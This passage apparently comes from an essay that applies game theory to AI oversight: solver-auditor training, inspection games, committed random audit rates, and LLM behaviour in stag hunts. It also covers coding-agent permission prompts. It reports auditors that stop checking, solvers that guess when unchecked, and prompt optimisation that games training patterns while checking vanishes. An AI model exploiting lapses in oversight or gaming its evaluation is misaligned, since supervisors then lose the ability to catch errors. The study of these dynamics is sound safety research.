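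This state is stable, but it fails the other two tests. No better equilibrium exists under the same payoffs, and the auditor's neglect is not a response to the solver's, because the auditor would ignore an aligned solver just as readily. The pair would leave this state only if someone made catching the solver more valuable or audits easier, and even then they would only move to the mixed equilibrium.

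An auditor can have reason to keep checking an aligned solver if the solver still makes honest mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues extend the model to include such mistakes, as well as reviews that sometimes give the wrong verdict. Suppose a tenth of a fully aligned solver's answers still fail review. With the same audit and false-positive costs as before, auditing every answer is worthwhile when the catch reward exceeds 4.7, since 0.1 × 4.7 covers the audit cost of 0.2 plus 0.9 × 0.3 for false positives. If the penalty gap is also large enough, it becomes stable for the solver always to comply and the auditor always to audit, though the auditor then bears the audit cost on every answer. Sentinel tasks, which contain deliberately planted errors, also give a checker something to find.

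Rewarding catches can also fail to produce thorough monitoring. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an authority delegates monitoring to an agent and sees only how many offenders the agent detects. Ten detections per hundred people could mean the agent checked half of them and 20 percent were offending, or checked a fifth and 50 percent were offending. The paper shows that when several levels of monitoring lead to the same count, the authority can obtain only the lowest. Raising the punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the highest level of monitoring the authority can obtain. A developer who judges an auditor only by the number of errors it flags has the same problem.

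### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach on programming problems, using two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The solver either wrote a Python program or abstained, the closest it could come to asking. The auditor read the program and either let it pass or wrote one test meant to expose a bug. The researchers then ran the code to see who was right.

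They scored each outcome by its value to the developer. A correct program that the auditor left alone counted 1, a caught error 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an uncaught error −1. The two models were trained on separate rewards, set by a controller. It chose one of eight reward schemes, trained each model under it for 75 steps, measured the developer's value and chose again, 80 times in all. For comparison, the researchers trained one pair under a fixed default scheme, one pair under fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and one solver with no trained partner. The table gives the share of answers that were wrong programs on 200 held-out problems.

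| Training | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed 0-or-1 rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

On 400 problems from a different benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards produced wrong programs 57 percent of the time, against 84 percent for the solver trained with 0-or-1 rewards. It also solved fewer problems, because it abstained much more often. But it tended to abstain on problems it would have gotten wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer the problems it had declined, 99 percent of its programs failed, compared with 85 percent when they forced it to answer every problem.

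The pair with fixed default rewards came closest to mutual neglect. A little over halfway through training, its auditor was letting 99.7 percent of programs pass. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's progress, which left the auditor too little to gain from inspecting. Yet about 60 percent of the solver's answers to held-out problems were still wrong at the end of training, so the auditor still had many errors to catch.

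The reward scheme suggests a further cause. The auditor earned 1 point for catching a wrong program, could lose 1 for a false alarm, lost 2 for an unusable test, and lost nothing for letting a wrong program pass. An auditor that produced an unusable test one time in five would lose an average of 0.4 points per attempt from those tests alone, so an auditor that was bad at writing tests could do best by staying silent. This resembles the exception above, in which an audit costs more than it brings in. The solver earned 0.1 points for abstaining and the same for a wrong program that nobody caught, so it had nothing to lose by guessing when the auditor was silent.

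So the solver's reluctance to abstain was a reasonable response to the auditor's silence. It is less clear that the auditor was silent in response to the solver, and nobody tested whether a more careful pair would have stayed careful under the same rewards. The researchers ran each kind of training only once. The reason for the improvement under changing rewards is also uncertain. The controller used each scheme 8 to 11 times and ended with almost equal estimates of their value, ranking the default scheme third. No comparison run switched schemes at random, so the gain may have come more from the switching itself than from the controller's choices.

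### The paradox of penalties among people

Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play the inspection game for money at the University of Leipzig. Half of them could steal from one another, and each potential thief had an inspector. A theft gained the thief 5 points and lost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. Everyone played 15 rounds with a punishment of 6 points and 15 with a punishment of 25, in one order or the other. The observed ranges below combine the middle half of the round-by-round rates from each of two experiments.

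| | Theft | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild punishment, predicted** | 50% | 83% |
| **Mild punishment, observed** | 54–72% | 48–64% |
| **Harsh punishment, predicted** | 50% | 20% |
| **Harsh punishment, observed** | 33–52% | 31–56% |

Inspectors inspected less when the punishment rose, as the theory predicts, but the drop was far smaller than predicted. Theft also fell, though the theory predicts no change. Rauhut and Junker reproduced this pattern with simulated players whose decisions were about half calculation and half chance. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports the same two effects, apparently from the same participants, and adds that people learn only slowly in this game.

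The theory also predicts that a larger reward for catching thieves reduces theft without increasing inspection. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this in an experiment with 200 people. Theft fell, but inspection also rose. In both cases people responded to the other side's incentives, as the theory predicts, but also to their own.

The effect of a fine depends on who receives it. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) starts from a version of the game in which theory predicts that fines deter violations and bonuses for compliance increase them. This need not contradict the paradox. If the inspector receives the fine, a larger fine also raises *r*, so the rate of cheating, *k*/*r*, falls. If the inspector has to pay a bonus whenever a check finds compliance, checking costs more and cheating rises. In the experiment, fines did deter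 violations.

An employer and an employee would together earn most if the employee worked and the employer never inspected, but this is not an equilibrium, because the employee would start to shirk. In *Discretionary sanctions and rewards in the repeated inspection game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues let employers reward or sanction the employee after each round of a repeated game, and found that rewards were more effective than sanctions. An inspector who meets the same agent repeatedly can therefore influence it in ways that the one-shot game leaves out, provided that the agent's later behavior depends on how the inspector has treated it.

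### Announcing an inspection rate

In all of these games, the inspector decides each time whether to check. The game changes if the inspector can announce a rate of checking and commit to it. The game theorist Michael Maschler introduced this idea, known as inspector leadership, and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir argue in *Inspection games* (2002) that it applies naturally to inspections.

To see the effect in the solver-auditor example, suppose the owner does the auditing herself and loses 1 on every misaligned answer she does not catch. The catch reward of 1 is then the loss she averts, and the other numbers stay the same. In the mixed equilibrium she loses about 0.38 per answer on average, whether she audits or not. If she instead commits to auditing slightly more than 20 percent of answers, the solver does best to comply every time. She still loses 0.5 on each audit, 0.2 in effort and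 0.3 for the false positive, but her average loss falls to about 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 per answer.

She audits at almost the same rate as before, but misalignment falls from 38 percent to zero. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds the same pattern when an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over time. A committed inspector uses the same randomized schedule as an uncommitted one, but the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, allow for false alarms and conclude that announcing the procedure still leads to legal behavior under reasonable assumptions.

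Commitment also removes the paradox of penalties, so a harsher penalty saves the owner auditing work without letting more errors through. With a penalty gap of 2, she needs to audit only slightly more than 10 percent of answers to keep the solver complying, and her loss falls to about 0.05 per answer.

The announced audit rate is hard for the owner to keep to. Once the solver complies, each audit lowers her payoff by 0.5 and finds nothing, so she is tempted to skip it. If she skips enough audits to affect the solver's training, the cycle starts again. The rate therefore has to be one she cannot change.

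Agarwal and colleagues propose one way to do this. Every answer the auditor flags goes to a judge, and software also sends each unflagged answer to the judge with a fixed probability. The software makes the random draw after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model has access to it. An error found this way can reduce both models' rewards, so not flagging an answer doesn't protect the auditor. In the example, the fixed probability must exceed 20 percent if the auditor never flags anything and the judge is perfect. If the judge condemns 80 percent of bad answers but also 10 percent of good ones, it must exceed 0.2/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 29 percent. Their experiments did not include this protocol.

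### Trust as reduced monitoring

The agent may also have earned a low rate of checking. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define trust as the extent to which one player checks another less. In their repeated games, checking what a partner did lowers a player's payoff. A trusting player checks every round until the partner has cooperated often enough, then checks only occasionally. If it catches the partner defecting, it goes back to checking every round.

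Such trust promoted cooperation most where the temptation to defect was strong, because it let players cooperate conditionally with less checking. It had the least effect in stag hunts, but it helped there too if players sometimes defected by mistake, since a player who is not checking does not retaliate.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, use this definition in a model of AI users and developers. A developer can make a safe product at an extra cost *c*, or an unsafe one that brings a penalty *v*. A user can use the product without ever checking it, never use it, or check every round and stop using it after finding it unsafe. Two other types of user check less often. One checks only occasionally after a run of safe rounds, and the other stops using the product after a run of unsafe rounds and checks occasionally whether it has improved.

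The table gives average payoffs per round for the three basic user strategies, with the user's payoff first. A safe product is worth *b* to the user, and having a user is worth *d* to the developer. Each check lowers the user's payoff by ε, and the game lasts *n* rounds. An unsafe product provides a share μ of the benefit *b*, where μ is negative if the product does the user more harm than good.

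| | Safe product | Unsafe product |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses, never checks** | *b*, *d* − *c* | μ*b*, *d* − *v* |
| **Never uses** | 0, −*c* | 0, 0 |
| **Checks, stops if unsafe** | *b* − ε, *d* − *c* | μ*b*/*n* − ε, (*d* − *v*)/*n* |

The top right cell describes an unsafe product that everybody uses and nobody checks. A developer who switches to a safe product changes their payoff from *d* − *v* to *d* − *c*, so they gain only if the penalty *v* exceeds the cost of safety *c*. A user who gives up the product goes from μ*b* to 0 and gains only if μ is negative. A user who starts to check goes from μ*b* to μ*b*/*n* − ε and loses whenever μ is positive. The state is therefore stable when the penalty is below the cost of safety and the unsafe product is still worth using. Bashir and colleagues reach the same condition by analyzing how the share of each strategy changes in large populations.

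### Why safety unravels

This example uses values from Bashir and colleagues' simulations (*b* = *d* = 4, *c* = 0.5, *v* = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and *n* = 10) and sets μ to 0.3. If every user checks at first, a safe product earns the developer 3.5 and an unsafe one only 0.39, because users leave the unsafe product after the first round. Developers therefore make safe products, and each user gets 3.5.

A user who stops checking gets a payoff of 4, so checking dies out. Developers can then raise their own payoff from 3.5 to 3.9 by dropping the safety measures. Users now get only 1.2, but they still have no reason to resume checking, because a user who checks and leaves gets −0.38.

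Users do better not to check, whatever the developer does. With a safe product, not checking gives the user 4 and checking gives 3.5. With an unsafe one, not checking gives 1.2 and checking gives −0.38. The game is therefore not a stag hunt, and the users' neglect is not a response to the developers'. Checking is worthwhile only if it might change what the user does next, and a user who finds this product unsafe still does best to keep using it. The unsafe state is bad only for users, since developers do better in it than in the safe one. As long as the penalty is below the cost of safety, no safer arrangement would be stable.

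The other combinations of penalty and harm lead to different outcomes. The table lists the stable states in which all users behave alike and all developers behave alike.

| | Penalty below cost of safety | Penalty above cost of safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe product still worth using** | Unsafe and widely used | Safe and widely used |
| **Unsafe product does net harm** | Unsafe and unused | Safe and widely used, or unsafe and unused |

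No cell in the table has both "safe and widely used" and "unsafe and widely used" as possible outcomes, because the first requires a penalty above *c* and the second a penalty below it. The bottom right cell contains a kind of stag hunt. With μ = −0.2 and a penalty of 1, users gain by adopting if more than a sixth of developers make safe products, and developers gain by making safe products if more than half of users adopt. Both sides prefer the safe equilibrium. But nobody uses the product in the bad equilibrium, so the problem there is mutual avoidance rather than mutual neglect, in which an agent works unchecked.

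Raising the penalty works in this model, unlike in the inspection game, because every unsafe developer whose product is in use incurs *v*, whether or not anybody checks. Bashir and colleagues treat the regulator as part of the rules rather than as a player. If the regulator had to pay for its own inspections and could cut them back once developers behaved, it would be in the same position as the inspector in the inspection game, and the paradox of penalties could return.

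In their simulations, the outcome depended on the cost of checking. They used a penalty of 0.1, below the cost of safety, and an unsafe product that did net harm (μ = −0.2). When the cost of checking was low, the strategy of quitting after repeated unsafe rounds spread among users, and developers moved to safe products. At a cost of 0.5, behavior cycled as in the inspection game, but across whole populations. Users stopped checking once products were safe, developers then cut corners, and more vigilant users came back. At a cost of 1, users gave up checking, developers exploited them, and users abandoned the product.

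A small share of users can keep developers honest by checking. With a penalty of 0.1, the payoffs above, and users who each check either every round or never, a developer earns less from an unsafe product than from a safe one once about 12 percent of users check and leave. (This figure follows from the payoff table and is not in the paper.) Those users protect the other 88 percent, who benefit without checking, but each checker would get a higher payoff by stopping.

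Bashir and colleagues found a related effect when they replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, in which each simulated user and developer learns from its own results. When users and developers chose at random 1 percent of the time, a checking cost of 2 led most of the checkers to stop checking, and developers turned to unsafe products. When they chose at random 10 percent of the time, 56 percent of developers still made safe products at that cost, because some users kept checking at random.

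## Which of two equilibria people and learning algorithms reach

When neglect and careful supervision are both stable, we still need to work out which one an agent and its supervisor will reach. Economists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed the distinction between payoff dominance and risk dominance in their 1988 theory, and they gave payoff dominance priority. They argued that if one equilibrium is better for everybody, rational players should expect each other to choose it. Harsanyi later changed his mind and put risk dominance first. Other theorists dropped the assumption of perfect rationality and asked where players would end up if they learned from experience and sometimes made mistakes.

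### Counting mistakes

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population that drifts towards whatever has worked better, while a few members choose at random in every period. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players respond to an incomplete record of what others did before, and occasionally make mistakes. In both models, as in Skyrms's account of the stag hunt, rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, because it takes fewer mistakes to reach it than to leave it.

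In a group of ten hunters with the payoffs from the first section, hunting stag is worthwhile only if more than 75 percent of the group does it. Each round, every hunter chooses the best response to the previous round but has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake. If all ten are hunting stag, three mistakes in the same round bring the share down to 70 percent and the group switches to hare, whereas switching from hare to stag takes eight mistakes in the same round. Three or more mistakes happen about once in 8,800 rounds, and eight or more about once in 230 trillion. At one round per second, the group would take an average of two and a half hours to switch from stag to hare and seven million years to switch from hare to stag.

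With 100 hunters, even the switch from stag to hare needs 26 simultaneous mistakes, which at one round per second would take far longer than the age of the universe to occur. The long-run prediction is then of little practical use. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison 1993) makes this point about large populations whose members all meet each other, where history largely determines what people do. If the hunters instead stand in a circle and each looks only at the two beside them, two adjacent mistakes can turn the whole circle to hare, because one hare-hunting neighbour is enough to make hare the better choice. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer 2010) surveys models of this kind.

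We can also count the mistakes needed to move a single pair from one state to the other. Suppose the invoice assistant and the owner each respond to what the other did with the last ten batches of payments. The assistant asks only if the owner examined more than 70 percent of them, and the owner examines only if the assistant asked about more than 65 percent. Three skipped examinations in a row are enough to end the careful state, because the assistant then stops asking, and after four batches without a question the owner stops examining too. If only the assistant makes mistakes, it would have to ask 12 times in a row to get the pair out of neglect.

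These counts assume that mistakes are equally likely in both states, which may be wrong. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites a proof by Bergin and Lipman that any stable state can be the one that lasts, given suitable error rates. A supervisor who finds checking tedious will skip checks more often than an agent asks an unnecessary question, which makes neglect even more likely. But a developer could make neglect less likely by having the agent ask at random from time to time. *Coalitional stochastic stability* also notes that switches come sooner when a population can move through a series of nearby states instead of making one large jump.

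### Large groups and fixed pairs

People do not always end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Each participant chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. They received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the *lowest* effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each participant earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned 10 cents.

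Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. A player who goes one unit above the rest pays 10 cents more and gains nothing, and one who goes one unit below saves 10 cents but loses 20. In groups of 14 to 16 people, effort collapsed, and by the tenth round the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups. When some of the same people played in fixed pairs, 12 of 14 pairs reached an effort level of 7.

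A simplified version of the game with only levels 1 and 7 shows why group size matters so much. Choosing 7 is the better choice if the player is more than 50 percent sure that nobody will choose 1. With one partner, the player only has to be that sure of one person. In a group of 15, a player who thinks the others choose independently has to be about 95 percent sure of each of them. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results on Coordination* (Crawford, 1991) also attributes the pattern to uncertainty about what others will do, and finds that traditional refinements of equilibrium theory don't explain it. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) points out that the participants were uncertain about nothing else.

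This result is encouraging because an agent and its supervisor are also a pair. At a threshold of exactly 50 percent, risk dominance favours neither outcome, yet most of the pairs still reached the better one. A player in a fixed pair who tries a high effort needs only one other person to follow, and can recover any initial loss in later rounds. Later reviewers disagree about how typical the failures in large groups are. Some call coordination failure common, while others conclude that it is the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

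The cost of effort also affects which equilibrium people reach. When van Huyck and colleagues made effort free, nearly everyone in the large groups chose 7, but effort fell again when the cost returned. Goeree and Holt varied the cost in two- and three-player games with changing partners. Effort was lower when the cost was higher, even though the set of equilibria was the same. A version of risk dominance for games with many effort levels predicts this. With two players, high effort is the safer choice if a unit of effort costs less than half of what a unit of joint effort brings. With more players, that fraction falls to one divided by the number of players. The two-player limit matches the condition for the Oversight Game with private costs. Making checks easier can therefore help even when neglect remains an equilibrium, but the large-group results suggest that the benefit may last only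 as long as checks stay easy.

Non-binding messages help players reach the better equilibrium more than theory might suggest. In stag hunt experiments published by Russell Cooper and colleagues in 1992, pairs almost never reached it when they could not communicate. They reached it about half the time when one player could announce an intention, and about nine times in ten when both could. This suggests that an agent's promise to flag doubtful payments would help more if the owner also promised to examine them.

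Little of this research involves a human playing with an AI. One exception is *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents*. Participants played a guessing game in which the winning number is a fixed fraction of the average guess, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. They chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against people, mainly because more of them chose zero. If supervisors also expect an AI to do its job properly, a supervisor and agent who already check and ask may find it easier to keep doing so. But the same expectation could lead a supervisor to take an agent's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

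### Why independent learners avoid the best joint action

Two learning algorithms can miss the better equilibrium even when both receive the same reward. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier demonstrated this in 1998 with the climbing game, in which two learners each choose A, B or C and both receive the number in the cell for that pair of choices.

| | Second plays A | Second plays B | Second plays C |
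|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **First plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A/A and B/B are both equilibria, and A/A is the best outcome. An independent learner averages the rewards from each of its own actions and ignores the other learner's action. While both still choose at random, the first learner averages about −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C. C also looks best to the second learner, so both start choosing C. The first then finds that B gives 6 instead of 5, and the second also switches to B, which gives 7. They don't move on to A/A, because a learner that tries A while the other plays B receives −30.

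A learner can undervalue its part of the best joint action because it tried that part when its partner wasn't doing the other. Researchers call this *relative overgeneralisation*. An agent whose early questions go to a supervisor who approves everything unread can similarly learn that asking isn't worthwhile, although it would be with a supervisor who checked.

More learners make the problem worse. In the version of the game in *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), *n* agents each have three actions. They receive *n* if all choose the best one, nothing if only some do, and *n*/2 if none does. If everyone chooses at random, all three actions have the same expected payoff when there are two agents. With three agents, each inferior action has twice the expected payoff of the best one, and with four agents it has four times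 as much.

Claus and Boutilier's penalty game adds the problem of choosing between two equally good outcomes. Two learners each choose A, B or C. They receive 10 if both choose A or both choose C, but a penalty if one chooses A and the other C. B brings 2 if both choose it and never less than 0. Against a partner who chooses at random, B has the higher expected reward when the penalty exceeds 8. The learners reached the best outcomes less often as the penalty grew.

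One remedy is for learners to give less weight to bad results. A lenient learner ignores many low rewards early in training, when its partner's exploration may have caused them. A hysteretic learner raises its estimates quickly when rewards are higher than expected and lowers them slowly when rewards are lower. In the extreme case, a learner that remembered only the best reward from each action in the climbing game would rate A at 11, B at 7 and C at 5, and choose A. Such optimism is dangerous when bad results have other causes. Because one question had once helped, an agent could keep interrupting a supervisor who never reads anything.

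Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer instead changed what the learners value. In their 2017 experiments, deep reinforcement learning agents that cared only about their own reward often settled on the safe, inferior equilibrium in stag hunts, including versions played on a grid. Agents did better when they also valued their partner's reward, even if only one of the two did. This is because a hunter who values the other's payoff needs less confidence that the other will hunt stag. In the numerical stag hunt, counting both players' payoffs equally lowers the threshold probability from 75 percent to 37.5 percent. If only one hunter changes, the two hunters' thresholds still add up to more than 100 percent, so hare remains risk-dominant, but less strongly.

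Their result agrees with the training runs of the Oversight Game, in which two learners that shared a reward and started out cautious ended up asking and overseeing at the risky steps. It also suggests that if the developer included harm to the owner in the agent's score, and not only the delay caused by questions, the agent would need less confidence in her before it asked.

### Language models in stag hunts

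Language models bring habits from their training into a game, and these habits differ widely. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of stag hunts. It used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios with the structure of simple two-player games. Of these, 317 are stag hunts, in which both sides do best if both take a cooperative step, such as adopting a safe practice, but a side that takes it alone does badly. On average, the 15 models tested chose the cooperative action 57 percent of the time.

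| Model | Cooperative choices in stag hunts |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 85% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 84% |
| **GPT-4o** | 72% |
| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | 70% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 55% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 31% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 26% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 20% |

Qwen3 8B, a small open model, also cooperated in 85 percent of cases, while the far larger Gemini 3 Pro did so in 31 percent, so general ability doesn't explain the ranking. Since each scenario was a single encounter, the rates are closest to a pair's first move, before either side has seen how the other behaves.

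*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports coordination rates between 62 and 85 percent for 25 models. This seems to show much more agreement among the models, but the measure pools six games, only two of which are stag hunts, so models could differ sharply on stag hunts without much effect on the overall rate.

A little communication has a large effect on models too. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a small study of a four-player stag hunt in which groups of four different models never cooperated without communication. When each model could first broadcast one word, cooperation rose to 96.7 percent. Groups of two same-family pairs cooperated 52.2 percent of the time without messages and 100 percent with them.

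El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, tested how fragile cooperation is in a four-player stag hunt. Each player gets 10 if all four hunt stag, a hare hunter always gets 3, and a stag hunter gets nothing if anyone hunts hare. When players could send one-word messages and none deceived the others, all four hunted stag in 77 percent of rounds. The researchers then made one player announce "stag" and hunt hare every time. The other players' rate of stag hunting fell from 98 percent in the first round to 43 percent in the second.

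After the first broken promise, the Mixtral and DeepSeek models switched to hare for the rest of the game, while the Qwen and Llama models mostly kept hunting stag, at a large loss to themselves. So if a supervisor promises to check and then approves everything unread, some agents may stop asking after the first time this happens, and others may keep asking for a long time.

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each player could see. In one setup, each player saw only two neighbours' messages. In the other, three of the players saw only a central player's messages. When told about the limits, all four players hunted stag in 5 percent of rounds in the first setup and in none in the second. When they weren't told, the rates were 100 and 80 percent. The loss of information alone therefore cannot explain the collapse in cooperation. El Mir and colleagues suspect that mentioning the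 limits made the models less certain of the unseen players' intentions. But the version that didn't mention the limits also left out the number of players, which may have made the game look less risky.

Messages are less useful when the players want different equilibria. In the game Battle of the Sexes, both players would rather be together than apart, but they disagree about where to go. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that communication between language models reduced coordination in this game. An agent and a supervisor who disagree on which decisions the agent should ask about may have a similar problem.

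### When models rely on an unspoken convention

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a different failure. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob guesses which. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which lowers the result by 5 points. She can instead signal with a light without losing points, but the two have never agreed on what the light means. Either player can also end the game for a point or less.

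Removing the wall guarantees 5 points. If Bob responds to the light with a guess, signalling is better than removing the wall only if Alice is more than 75 percent sure that he will read the signal correctly, the same threshold as in the numerical stag hunt. Several leading models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro treated "light on means cat" as natural, while GPT-5.2 favoured "light on means dog". Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on for either animal, so their signal carried no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall.

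Here the models took too much risk, whereas hare hunters take too little. But the models' mistake still resembles neglect, because they avoided a visible loss by assuming that the partner would understand without it. An agent does the same when it skips a question because it thinks the owner's wishes are obvious. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but newer models are not always better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

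Hayler and colleagues improved the results by giving all the models the same written general principles for coordination. The models then consistently took the guaranteed 5 points. A company could write similar principles for when its agents should ask and when its staff should check, although Hayler and colleagues did not test the models with a human partner.

### Models that can pay to check for each other

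*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) reports the experiment closest to mutual neglect. Two agents each choose among several options, one of which is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can use its first move to do a small task of its own, or give up some payoff to check the other's case and post a warning. With Malenfant's standard weights, multiplied by 100, the payoffs are as follows if both agents do their tasks and use the warnings correctly.

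| | Other checks | Other does own task |
|---|---|---|
| **Checks** | 55, 55 | −10, 50 |
| **Does own task** | 50, −10 | 35, 35 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to check and also for neither to check, and both agents prefer the first. But an agent gains by checking only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the other will check too, so risk dominance strongly favours neglect. The models' behaviour varied greatly.

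| Model | How often it checked | Both made the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 100% | 100% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 90% | 78% |
| **Muse Spark 1.1** | 51% | 22% |
| **Nemotron-3 Ultra** | 44% | 20% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 27% | 0% |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | 11% | 1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept checking even when it could have gained by stopping, so its choices followed what was good for the pair more closely than what was good for each agent alone. On the same scale, a check costs 10 in the table, and checking remains a best response to a partner who checks as long as the cost is no more than 15. At a cost of 30, mutual checking is worth no more than mutual neglect, and an agent whose partner checks gains 15 by not checking. Sol still checked 70 percent of the time at that cost, and the rate fell to 4 percent only when the cost reached 40.

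That may have been easier because the two agents seem to have run on the same model. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices seemed correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves. If two agents expect to choose alike, they need only compare the outcomes on the table's diagonal, where their choices match, and checking is clearly better. An agent has no such reason to expect a human supervisor's choice to match its own.

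Expecting a partner to think the same way can mislead a player even when the partner is a copy. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner in the cat-and-dog game was an identical copy, the share of cases in which it removed the wall fell from about 75 percent to 5 percent. It then always turned the light on, so the copy could learn nothing from the light. The expectation helps when one joint outcome is plainly best, but it doesn't help a player choose between two equally good conventions.

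Claude Fable 5 rarely checked in the full game, but when Malenfant replaced its partner with a script that always did its part, Fable checked in 98 percent of the decisions in which checking lowered its own payoff. Doubt about the partner could explain the difference. However, about half of Fable's responses in the full game broke the format rules, so the two settings may have tested different things.

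### What changes with a supervisor

The fixed pairs in van Huyck and colleagues' study had equal roles and payoffs. Cobben and colleagues also chose only symmetric games, because they wanted to study the choice to cooperate apart from differences in power and information. An agent and its supervisor differ in both power and information, so neither study shows which of them is more likely to make the first move, or whether the other would follow.

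In the invoice example, the owner could try to end the mutual neglect by checking more first. She would lose $74 in a month when she examined 20 payments that the assistant had not flagged. The careful state is worth $40 a month more to her than neglect, so she would recover the money within two months if the assistant responded at once. But the assistant may never notice her checks, because a month in which she opens 20 random payments and finds them all correct looks the same to it as a month in which she opens none.

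The assistant could also go first, asking questions for a month and losing 40 points. It would then have to tell from the owner's answers whether she had read the questions. Only two of the 20 payments it flags are wrong, so a careful owner approves the other 18. If the questions come in random order, a careful owner would approve all of the first ten 24 percent of the time, while a careless owner who approves everything would always do so. Participants in a fixed pair had better evidence, because anyone who chose 7 could work out from their earnings exactly what their partner had done. The owner could give the assistant similar evidence by recording which entries she had opened. A planted error would also help, because only someone who read the question would catch it.

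When a company retrains or replaces the model behind an agent, the agent's behavior can change suddenly while the supervisor keeps her old habits. Human pairs seldom face this problem. In Cobben and colleagues' stag hunts, cooperative choices fell from 72 percent with GPT-4o to 55 percent with GPT-5.1 and 31 percent with GPT-5.2. Affonso tested games in which each player gains by defecting. Among small OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, but it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across generations of Google's Flash models. A supervisor who learned to rely on one version's questions could find that the next version asks far fewer.

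Malenfant's attempts to improve the models' prompts show how checking can disappear without a visible loss. An automatic method rewrote the prompts of Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score. The share of games in which both agents chose correctly rose from 22 to 100 percent, while checking fell from 51 percent to almost zero. The new prompts relied on a pattern in the training games: the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed this pattern, the new prompts succeeded in 12.5 percent of games, compared with 89 percent for the original prompts. When he reversed it, the new prompts never succeeded, while the original prompts succeeded in every game.

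Training on records from many customers also makes an assistant's behaviour depend less on how its own owner responds. Suppose every owner has the payoffs of the invoice example and the developer sets one rule for all of them. Asking then raises the average score only if more than about 70 percent of owners examine what the assistant flags. If 60 percent do, training will favour not asking, even for the owners who would have examined what was flagged. The result for fixed pairs applies only if the agent can learn, or the owner can set, how this particular owner responds.

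## Coding agents and their users: who asks and who checks

Programmers were the first to use AI agents on a large scale, so coding agents provide the best data on how asking and checking work in practice. Most published figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic sets one default for when Claude Code asks the user, as the invoice assistant's developer would, but each user can change it.

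Claude Code can hand a decision to its user in three ways. The first is the permission prompt. In Manual mode, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains, the program stops before most actions that edit a file, run a shell command or reach the network, and the user approves or refuses. Fixed rules about the type of action trigger the prompt, so the user sees the same prompt however sure the model is that a command is harmless.

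In plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a plan, which the user approves or sends back before editing starts. The agent can also use a separate tool to ask the user a clarifying question, such as which of two designs to use. Only the clarifying question depends on the agent's own doubt, so it most closely matches asking in the formal models.

### What users approve

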